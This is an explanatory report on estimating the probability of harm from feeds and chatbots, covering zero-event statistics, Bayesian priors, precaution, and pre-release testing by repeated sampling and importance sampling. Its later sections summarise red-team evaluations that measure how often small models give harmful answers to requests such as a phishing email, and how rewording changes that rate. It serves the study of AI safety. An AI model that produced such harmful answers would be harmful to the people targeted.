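# Estimating the probability of harm from recommender systems and language models when their effects are uncertain

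## What the probability of harm means for recommenders and language models

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. A language model is a transformer, a type of neural network, trained to predict text. A chatbot is a language model that a company offers for conversation. Both recommenders and language models reach very large populations. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted at least 700 million people using the leading AI systems each week and warned that evidence about the risks is slow to emerge.

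People often worry that a feed might worsen a teenager's mood or spread a false rumour, or that a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice. Most people who see such a post or answer probably come to no harm, but some do, depending on who they are, where they are and what they do next. Anyone estimating the probability of harm must first specify which event that probability refers to.

### How the systems choose what to show

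Social media feeds mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the likes, replies, shares and viewing time a post will probably get from a particular user. The prediction is based on how similar users have reacted to similar posts (*Recommended Selves*, 2026).

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that its 2023 recommender gathered about 1,500 candidate posts each time a user opened the feed. For each post, the system estimated the probability of each possible reaction, multiplied each probability by a fixed weight (such as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like) and added up the results. It then ranked the posts by their totals, highest first.

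In an invented example, post A has a 2% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a repost and a 5% chance of a like. Its score is 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.025, or about 0.31. Post B has only a 0.5% chance of a reply, but a 10% chance of a repost and a 40% chance of a like, so it scores 0.07 + 0.10 + 0.20, or about 0.37, and ranks higher. X has since replaced the prediction model and cut the reply weight to 5. Heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that the newer model works from each user's history of likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes. The score is still a sum of predicted reactions, with no term that estimates what the post does to the user afterwards.

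A language model instead calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one partly at random, adds it to the answer and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The same question can therefore get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small, freely downloadable models, twenty times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests did not always get the same kind of response (a refusal, partial help or full help). Those percentages may not hold for the large commercial chatbots, but the sampling that produces the variation is standard. Even a single fixed query therefore has a probability of getting an unsafe answer, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call its elicitation probability in *Forecasting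 Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

### Harm, risk and two kinds of uncertainty

Harm here means a setback to a person's or group's health, safety, rights or interests. An output that might cause harm is a hazard. The distinction matters because most of what researchers can easily count is outputs, not the harm that follows from them. In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compare a model's behaviour to a bottle of bleach, which is a hazard because it can cause a chemical burn, the harm. They add that false information from a chatbot may be a high risk when someone asks about politics but a low one when someone is writing a story.

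Risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. This definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) identifies as the root of many product-safety standards. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. The paper also describes an older scheme by Kaplan and Garrick, in which an analyst writes down a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Starting from a scenario is useful because a phrase like "the probability that this app is harmful" doesn't specify one.

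Uncertainty about a harm comes in two kinds. Chance (aleatoric) uncertainty is the variation that remains even when the probabilities are known, as with a fair die. Knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty comes from not knowing the probabilities or which outcomes are possible. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 10,000 questions and sees no dangerous answer. If the true rate is one in a million, a clean result is almost certain, but if it is one in ten thousand, a clean result still happens about 37% of the time. The result therefore does little to distinguish the two rates, though at a million queries a day the first would produce about one dangerous answer daily and the second about a hundred. More testing would reduce the uncertainty about the rate, but which users get a dangerous answer would still depend on chance.

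Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as missing knowledge can depend on what the analyst knows. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people treat as pure chance, although someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the landing better than by guessing. Similarly, if one person in a thousand reacts badly to a diet video, this looks like chance to an analyst who knows nothing about the users, but knowing which of them have an eating disorder would remove much of the uncertainty.

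Some knowledge uncertainty cannot be quantified. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that people adapt general-purpose models to tasks their makers never planned for. It is easy to foresee that someone will trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but much less clear how anyone could estimate the probability of that before the model is widely used. There are also some uses that nobody foresees.

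### From an output to a harmed person

Harm from either system arrives through a series of steps, the harm chain. The system produces an output, a person is exposed to it, the exposure has an effect on that person, and effects on many people may add up to a wider social effect. A chatbot states a wrong dose, a patient reads it, the patient takes the dose and falls ill, and, if this happens often enough, hospitals fill or people stop trusting medical advice. For a single person the probabilities multiply:

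P(harm) = P(output) × P(exposure, given the output) × P(effect, given the exposure)

An error in any factor leads to an error in the final estimate, and no single kind of evidence covers all the factors. Tests before release measure the first factor. Audits with simulated users show what a feed offers to a certain kind of account, and usage records show what real people received. Randomised experiments can measure effects on people, usually over weeks. Health statistics record illness and injury, but often not what the person saw on a screen.

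The effect step also needs a comparison group of similar people who do not use the system, because some people who fall ill after asking a chatbot for advice would have fallen ill anyway. The base rate is how often people in that group fall ill. Only the excess over the base rate is attributable harm, meaning harm that would not have happened without the system.

Disaster researchers split risk in a similar way. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and usually expresses it as a probability of loss over a given period. In an earthquake zone, the hazard is the earthquake, the exposure is the people and buildings in the zone, and the vulnerability is how easily those buildings collapse. In the harm chain, the output step corresponds to the hazard, and vulnerability strongly influences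 whether an exposure has an effect. Zanotti and his co-authors argue that, under this scheme, recommender systems on the largest platforms can be high-risk even if hazard and vulnerability are both low, because exposure is so high.

Some versions add a further term. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) borrows a version from climate science that includes the response to a hazard. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues want assessors to look at a country's capacity to cope and adapt as well as at the model.

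The analogy with earthquakes is imperfect because a recommender chooses posts based on who is viewing them. A person who lingers on distressing videos may be shown more of them, in which case hazard, exposure and vulnerability rise together. Multiplying their population averages would understate the risk to that person.

### Choosing the event

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses a weather forecast to show that a probability means little until someone specifies the event. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days, or that rain is 40% likely at any given minute, in which case rain at some point in the day is close to certain. For an AI system, the event might be "this interaction causes harm" or "some interaction causes harm this year". The second is far more probable because the risk accumulates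 over people and over time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, supply convenient numbers: a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query, and a million queries a day. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one a day. The chance of at least one is a different quantity:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

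Angell and colleagues treat the two as approximately equal, but that works only when the expected number is well below one. On 37% of days there would be no harmful output at all, and on some days there would be two or three. If each user sends ten queries a day, the same system yields all of these figures:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| One answer is harmful | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One user gets at least one harmful answer in a year | about 1 in 275 |
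| Someone gets a harmful answer today | 63% |
| Someone gets a harmful answer this year | practically 100% |

The calculation assumes that harmful answers occur independently and at a steady rate, which may not be true in practice. Suppose they came only from a faulty update that was live one day in a hundred and produced a hundred of them that day. The average would still be one a day, but the chance of at least one on a randomly chosen day would drop to 1%. The calculation also counts harmful answers, not injuries. If one in fifty led to an injury, the 365 harmful answers expected in a year would injure about seven people.

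The choice of event also makes a large difference in real data. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. A second language model acted as grader, labelling each answer for safety, and rated roughly one conversation in five as high-risk. Depending on the country, between 52% and 62% of users who had asked about health had received at least one high-risk answer. This share would be even larger if high-risk answers were spread evenly, because these users averaged about twenty health conversations each, and at a rate of one in five, almost anyone with twenty would have had at least one. Heavy users account for some of the difference, and the risk probably also clusters in certain people and topics. All of these figures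 come from risk scores, and the study did not observe anyone's health.

Feeds present a harder case, which Gasiola and colleagues also raise. Each post might affect a user's mental health very slightly, with many harmless posts in between, and the total over months might still be serious. There may be no single post that causes a setback anyone would call harm, so the estimated probability of harm is near zero for every post, even though it is not near zero for a year of the feed. The estimate must therefore cover a year, or another period long enough for the effect to build up.

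This lets people choose the event that suits their conclusion. A company that wants a small number can report the probability of harm in a single interaction, while a critic can report the probability over a year. Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when a company does this, and recommend requiring estimates under more than one interpretation.

### The same output in different lives

Even for a well-chosen event, the probability varies from person to person. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the same health and finance advice from three chatbots twice, first without information about the user and then with a user profile. The score fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, but stayed level or rose slightly for users with low vulnerability. The profiles were invented, and the exact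 scores depend on the grader and its instructions.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the same pattern with real people. When a user's earlier conversations had revealed something relevant to health, about a quarter of the answers that had looked acceptable in isolation were rated high-risk once the grader had that information. Ratings of fitness advice changed most. For example, a workout plan that is harmless to most adults is dangerous to someone recovering from surgery.

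The probability of harm depends on the setting as well as the person. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a formal report is filed at work. The same words typed into a chatbot at home would not have led to a report. Testing the language model alone would miss this harm, because it comes from the other systems the company has connected to the model.

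Users and systems also change each other. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) cites evidence that watching at least a quarter of a TikTok video significantly affects what the app recommends next. A probability of harm measured this month may therefore be out of date once the feed and the viewer have adjusted to each other.

On a feed, one person's reactions also affect what other people see. In a set of posts from X about the 2024 US election, Li and Gao compared posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46% for high-credibility ones, so more of the engagement with low-credibility posts came from quick reactions such as likes and reposts. In a simulation of X's ranking, those quick reactions compensated for the missing replies, and the posts got more exposure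 than they would have if the system had required replies or quotes before promoting them. Someone who likes a false story without reading it may therefore help spread it to strangers. The simulation tracks only exposure, so it doesn't show whether those strangers would believe the story.

Recommenders and language models can affect people who don't use them. In one conversation that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease. The infant bears the risk of that advice, so a study that tracks only the health of chatbot users would miss any resulting harm.

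## Ways to state a probability when evidence is thin

For many of the harms people fear, the available data contain no cases. Suppose a company asks a new health chatbot 1,000 questions, randomly sampled from those patients ask, and a faultless grader finds no dangerous answers. The company expects a billion queries after release and wants to know how many answers will be dangerous.

### No cases in 1,000 tests

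The simplest estimate is the observed frequency, 0 out of 1,000, or zero. Frequentist statisticians, who treat a probability as a long-run frequency, call this the maximum likelihood estimate because it is the rate that makes the data most probable. It works well once some events have occurred, but poorly before that. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) gives the example of a hospital where 100 heart patients stay in ordinary beds and none has a cardiac arrest, which doesn't show that the risk is zero. The estimate would also be zero after only ten tests without harm, so a company that relies on it has a reason to test very little.

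A frequentist can add an upper bound. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The formula is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons reporting operations without complications. For the chatbot, it gives 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, gives the same figure for a side effect absent from a trial of 1,000 people. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 3 million dangerous answers.

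The 95% means that if the rate were 0.3% or higher, 1,000 clean tests would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%. More confidence requires a higher bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided 99% interval, which for 1,000 clean tests runs from zero to 0.53%. Its samples of answers to a single harmful prompt included no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, so a clean result applies only to the settings tested.

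The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate itself, because it depends heavily on the number of tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes guidance that drug companies should use the rule of three for side effects discovered only after approval. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. If none of the 300 patients in a trial had the side effect, the rule gives 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million.

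### Starting from a prior

Bayesian statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they can assign probabilities to the possible values of the rate of dangerous answers. They start with a prior, which describes what they believe before the tests, and update it with the results. A common prior is the beta distribution, whose two parameters, *a* and *b*, act like counts of dangerous and safe answers from earlier tests. If *n* more tests produce no dangerous answers, the expected rate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

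An analyst who claims to know nothing might choose a beta prior with a = b = 1, which makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 1,000 tests without a dangerous answer, the expected rate is then 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. Another standard choice, a = b = 0.5 (the Jeffreys prior), gives half that, 0.05%, although statisticians call both priors "noninformative". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) adds that both priors put half their probability on rates above 50%. Hardly anyone believes that a new chatbot has a 50% chance of giving dangerous answers more than half the time.

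They recommend building the prior from actual knowledge. Suppose the company's previous chatbot gave one dangerous answer per 10,000 questions, and the company thinks this record is worth as much as 10,000 tests of the new one. Then a = 1 and b = 9,999, and the expected rate after the tests is 1/11,000. Quigley and colleagues offer a shortcut that needs no prior, 2/(5n), which they chose to keep the largest expected error small. All of these methods use the same 1,000 clean tests:

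| Method | Rate | Dangerous answers per billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Prior based on the previous chatbot | 0.009% | 91,000 |
| Quigley and colleagues' shortcut | 0.04% | 400,000 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.05% | 500,000 |
| Uniform prior (a = b = 1) | 0.1% | 1 million |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 0.3% | 3 million |

The figure of 91,000 comes almost entirely from the prior. The company expected a rate of 0.01% before testing, and the tests lowered that estimate only to 0.009%. Anyone who doubts that the new chatbot resembles the old one has no reason to accept the figure.

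Using the highest estimate for one probability can lead to underestimating another. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. Her chance of having it was 1.8% when the rule-of-three bound was used as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% when the rate was based on what experts knew about the test. The bound gave a higher false-positive rate, which made the disorder seem less likely. Similarly, overestimating the false-alarm rate of software that flags chatbot users in crisis could lead people to take each alarm less seriously.

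Quigley and colleagues warn that multiplying several upper bounds gives a result far more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests. In the harm chain, an analyst who multiplies 95% upper bounds on the output, the exposure and the effect gets a product that the true risk is very unlikely to reach.

### When the tests do not resemble real use

All of these calculations assume that the test questions are a random sample of real ones. Suppose the testers write only in English, and the chatbot answers dangerously whenever someone writes in another language that makes up 1% of real queries. None of the 1,000 tests produces a dangerous answer, but the true rate is 1%, more than three times the upper bound. At that rate, a billion queries produce 10 million dangerous answers. Testing another 100,000 English questions would lower the bound without revealing the problem.

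Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean test limits the rate for the kind of questions in the test, but places no limit on the rate in use without an assumption linking those questions to real ones. That assumption is often doubtful. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble what deliberate attackers type.

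Tests can also repeat one another. If testers write 25 variants of each question, a chatbot that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 tests provide about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1%.

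*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study finds no cases of harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many people they followed, and for how long. If a grader misses half of all dangerous answers, the chatbot's upper bound doubles to 0.6%. A feed's effects may build up over months, so the length of the study may matter more than the number of people in it.

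### Belief and Plausibility

For some wider social effects, there is nothing to count, and the main evidence is expert opinion. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability expresses such opinions poorly. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Lohn suggests using two numbers from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics, instead. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

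Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three visible sides. One has a star, two are blank, and nobody knows what is on the other three. The Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might also have stars. Someone who wants a single probability might go by the visible sides and say 1/3. The difference between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is ignorance. Looking at the hidden sides would eliminate it, although the roll would still be random.

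The same method works for chatbot records. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations and judge 10 harmful and 890 harmless, but cannot decide about the other 100. For a conversation picked at random, the Belief that it is harmful is 1% and the Plausibility is 11%. If the reviewers leave out the undecided cases, they get 10/900, or 1.1%, and a reader would not know that the true share could be ten times as high.

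Lohn represents expert opinion with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the probability that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.25. That figure could come from experts who think they know all they need to, [0.25, 0.75, 0], or from experts who have almost no evidence either way, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 0.25 in both cases. The Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second.

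The sceptics in the same study gave a probability of 0.001, compared with the concerned group's 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief. If the sceptics' numbers were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree on the case against it. Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, so this is only a possibility. The probability also depends on the convention used to convert the numbers. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of 0.499 instead of 0.25.

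When experts' estimates are combined, the result depends on how their remaining probability and any contradictions are treated. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign the remaining probability to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1. If both instead assign it to "no catastrophe", the weight on agreement is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for no catastrophe, and the remaining 0.29 is contradiction. Dempster's rule drops the contradiction and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

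Two opinions can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst prefers. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume independent evidence, which experts who have read the same papers don't have. Lohn's practical advice, which depends less on the formulas, is to ask experts for a probability and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

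### Why one probability may be enough for a decision

Many Bayesians would reply that a decision needs only one probability. Elga (2010) defends this view in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* with two bets on a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both.

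Anyone with a single probability of rain will take at least one bet, because A is favourable below 60% and B is favourable above 40%. If someone says only that the probability is between 10% and 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. Many of the rules philosophers have proposed for such cases allow the person to refuse first A and then B. Using the midpoint, 45%, would avoid the problem, but the person would then bet exactly as if they had a single probability.

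Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable series of choices. Even if Elga is right about choices, a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose two chatbots are both expected to give dangerous answers 0.1% of the time, based on the equivalent of one dangerous answer in 1,000 tests for the first and 100 in 100,000 for the second. There is a 5% chance that the first chatbot's true rate is above 0.3%, and practically no chance of this for the second. If each then gives one dangerous answer in 100 further tests, the estimate for the first rises to 0.18%, while the estimate for the second stays at about 0.1%.

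If two language models have the same average estimated probability of giving a dangerous answer, a company that had to release one today, and cared only about the expected number of dangerous answers, could treat them as equal. A company deciding whether to pay for more tests would also need to know how uncertain each estimate is. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the full Bayesian distribution, which includes this uncertainty, whereas the average alone leaves it out.

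### Strength of knowledge

Even a full distribution omits doubts about the assumptions behind it, so risk researchers have proposed reporting a separate judgement of how well founded a probability is. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, describe Flage and Aven's 2009 scheme, in which the analyst rates the knowledge behind a probability as strong, moderate or weak, based on such things as the data, methods and key assumptions. The knowledge behind the 0.1% for the health chatbot might be rated moderate if the questions came from real patients, and weak if the testers made them up.

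Even careful work on a new system may receive a weak rating, because there may be very little data to draw on. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among risk researchers that a probability with such a rating is more informative and trustworthy than one with other kinds of uncertainty judgement. But the rating has no fixed meaning for a decision, so a regulator can't tell from it how much to raise or lower the probability.

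Wilson and colleagues also show how a precise-looking figure can rest on a weak assumption. They reanalysed data from a language model that ranked the résumés of equally qualified white and Black men. They counted a ranking as discriminatory if one group's selection rate was below 80% of the other's, and found that 55% of rankings were discriminatory (95% confidence interval 54% to 57%). With a cut-off of 67%, the share fell to 21% (20% to 22%). Both intervals are narrow because there was plenty of data, but they are far apart because it is unclear where harm begins, and more rankings would not settle that. The probability could therefore be stated as a range, from about 20% to 57%.

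### Combining probability and severity

Multiplying the probability of each harm by its severity and adding up the products gives the expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E stands for each possible harm, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity. In the following example, all the numbers are invented and severity is in points:

| Harm | Chance per user per year | Severity | Product |
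|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong dose kills the user | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| A feed worsens an eating disorder and the user needs hospital care | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| A false story costs the user money | 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Late-night scrolling costs the user sleep | 1 in 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The total is 0.36 points per user per year. More than half comes from lost sleep, and the fatal dose contributes least. An extreme harm can count as minimal because it is rare, which Gasiola and colleagues call the blind spot of expected risk. Someone who thinks a death is more than 10,000 times as bad as lost sleep could give it a higher score, but many harms have no agreed unit. Gasiola and colleagues argue that violations of rights can often be ranked by severity without assigning them numerical values, but multiplying a probability by a rank does not give a meaningful result.

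Regulators can avoid multiplying probability by severity if they screen for one of them first. Suppose a regulator can study only two of the four harms closely and will then act on one. If it screens for severity first, it keeps the fatal dose and the eating disorder, then acts on the eating disorder because it finds that harm more probable. If it screens for probability first, it keeps lost sleep and the false story, then acts on the false story because it finds that harm more severe. If it had ranked all four by expected risk, it would have acted on lost sleep.

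The order of screening changes the result because the regulator drops some harms after looking at only their severity or only their probability. The order would make no difference if the regulator applied one fixed cut-off for severity and another for probability to all four harms. Screening for severity first is practical when evidence is thin, because the regulator can limit the laborious work of estimating probabilities to the most severe harms. Gasiola and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as mostly severity-first.

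Thin evidence also makes the blind spot worse. Suppose the only evidence about fatal doses was a study that followed 1,000 users for a year and recorded no deaths. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the death rate at 0.3%, so the product could be as high as 30 points, more than eighty times the total for all four harms in the table. A low expected risk is reassuring only if there is good evidence that the probability is low.

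### Precaution and lost benefits

In EU law, the precautionary principle has long justified preventive measures before the science is settled. Gasiola and colleagues describe this caution numerically as using the upper bound of a harm's probability. Someone more worried about unnecessary regulation would use the lower bound, which is zero when there have been no cases.

The case for precaution is strongest when a system will reach many people before anyone can detect harm. Suppose 1,000 patients try a health chatbot, none comes to harm, and a million people are waiting to use it. The upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.3%, which allows for 3,000 injured users. Some of those injuries could be permanent, whereas if the company waits, it can still release the chatbot next year.

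The main objection to using the upper bound is that it ignores the benefits people lose while the chatbot is withheld. Suppose the chatbot would also get 2,000 people to a doctor in time to treat a serious illness, and that each such benefit matters as much as one injury. At the upper bound, the chatbot still does more harm than good. At the 0.1% from a uniform prior, it injures 1,000 people and helps 2,000, so withholding it does more harm than releasing it. A defender of precaution can answer that the 2,000 is also a guess and the true number may be zero. But someone who always assumes the worst about a new system, and never about going without it, has decided against the system before weighing the evidence.

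Gasiola and colleagues favour weighing a system's expected harms against its benefits and the costs of regulating it. Kaur shows how to account for the consequences of a release decision without inflating the probability. If releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the company should release only when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to L. Suppose L is 100 and the odds start out even. If an unsafe system has a failure rate of 1% and a safe one has a rate of 0.5%, then 1,000 tests without a failure reduce the odds to about 1 to 150, which is low enough for release. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same tests reduce the odds only to about 0.6 to 1, and release would require about 9,200 tests without a failure. If delaying a safe system were as bad as releasing an unsafe one, L would be 1 and 1,000 tests would be enough even at these lower rates.

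This makes the disagreement about costs explicit, but it requires values for L and the starting odds, which are largely guesses when little is known. A company can learn more by releasing the chatbot to a small group first. With 10,000 users, an injury rate of 0.3% would produce about 30 injuries, while seeing no injuries would lower the upper bound on the rate to 0.03%. This works only for injuries that appear soon and that someone would trace to the chatbot.

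## Testing language models before release

Before release, a company can choose every question a language model gets and read every answer, so the output is the easiest step of the harm chain to measure. The usual test asks the model a few hundred or a few thousand questions and collects one answer to each. After release, the model may answer billions. By the rule of three, a model that gives no dangerous answers in the test could still give a great many after release. Researchers have tried to improve on this test by getting more information from each question and by using questions that people have already asked.

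### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A model picks its words partly at random, so a test that collects one answer per question can miss harmful answers. Angell and colleagues measured how much such a test misses. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, including one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests was a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's safety training. Five small, freely downloadable models answered each request once with random word choice switched off, and then 10,000 times with it switched on, at a temperature of 1. A language model trained for the purpose graded the answers.

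| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one answer each | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rises from 5 requests to about 232. Testing more answers can also reveal differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on the one-answer test but differ by ten percentage points with more answers.

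The 74% is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so it is relevant to an attacker who can keep asking until something works. Someone who asks once is much less likely to get a harmful answer.

The result also depends heavily on the grader. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would still flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests that never got a harmful answer. But false alarms probably don't explain most of the rise. The same grader flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms could account for most of Llama's 74% only if Llama's safe answers were much easier to mistake for harmful ones.

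Small changes in wording can also affect the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt at trickery, and the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A company that tested only the original wording would have concluded that the model handles this topic safely.

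### Importance sampling

Generating ten thousand answers to each of 313 requests means more than three million answers per model, which is too many to generate routinely. Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a rare event with fewer samples. It involves sampling from a source where the event is common, then reweighting the results to correct for the change of source.

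Here, the source is an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers far more often. The tester collects *k* answers from it and calculates

P(harmful answer) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if the grader labels it harmful and 0 if not. The original model would write exactly that answer with probability p(x), and the altered model would write it with probability q(x). The tester can calculate both by multiplying the probabilities that each model assigns to the successive pieces of text in the answer.

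Suppose, unrealistically, that there is only one possible harmful answer, and that the original model writes it once in 10,000 times and the altered model once in five. If we sample 500 answers from the original model, there is a 95% chance that none will be harmful. If we sample 500 from the altered model, about 100 will be. Each harmful answer gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, which is the original model's probability of writing the harmful answer.

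A harmful answer can be worded in countless ways, each with its own weight. The estimate is most precise when the altered model gives harmful answers in the same proportions as the original. If the altered model almost never gives a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, a small sample will probably miss that kind and the estimate will be too low.

Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The brute-force results are imprecise for rare answers. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Importance sampling also needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial chatbot without the company's help.

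### Forecasting the worst query

Importance sampling estimates the elicitation probability of a query the tester already has. After release, people will type untested queries, and some will have higher elicitation probabilities than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest of these probabilities using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

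The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ψ(n) = c + d × ln n, where ψ(n) is the score that only one query in n reaches.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

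The straight line is an assumption. For many distributions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns, and the scores fall on a straight line if that pattern is the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues give some theoretical reasons to expect the Gumbel distribution, but their main reason for assuming it is that it often fits.

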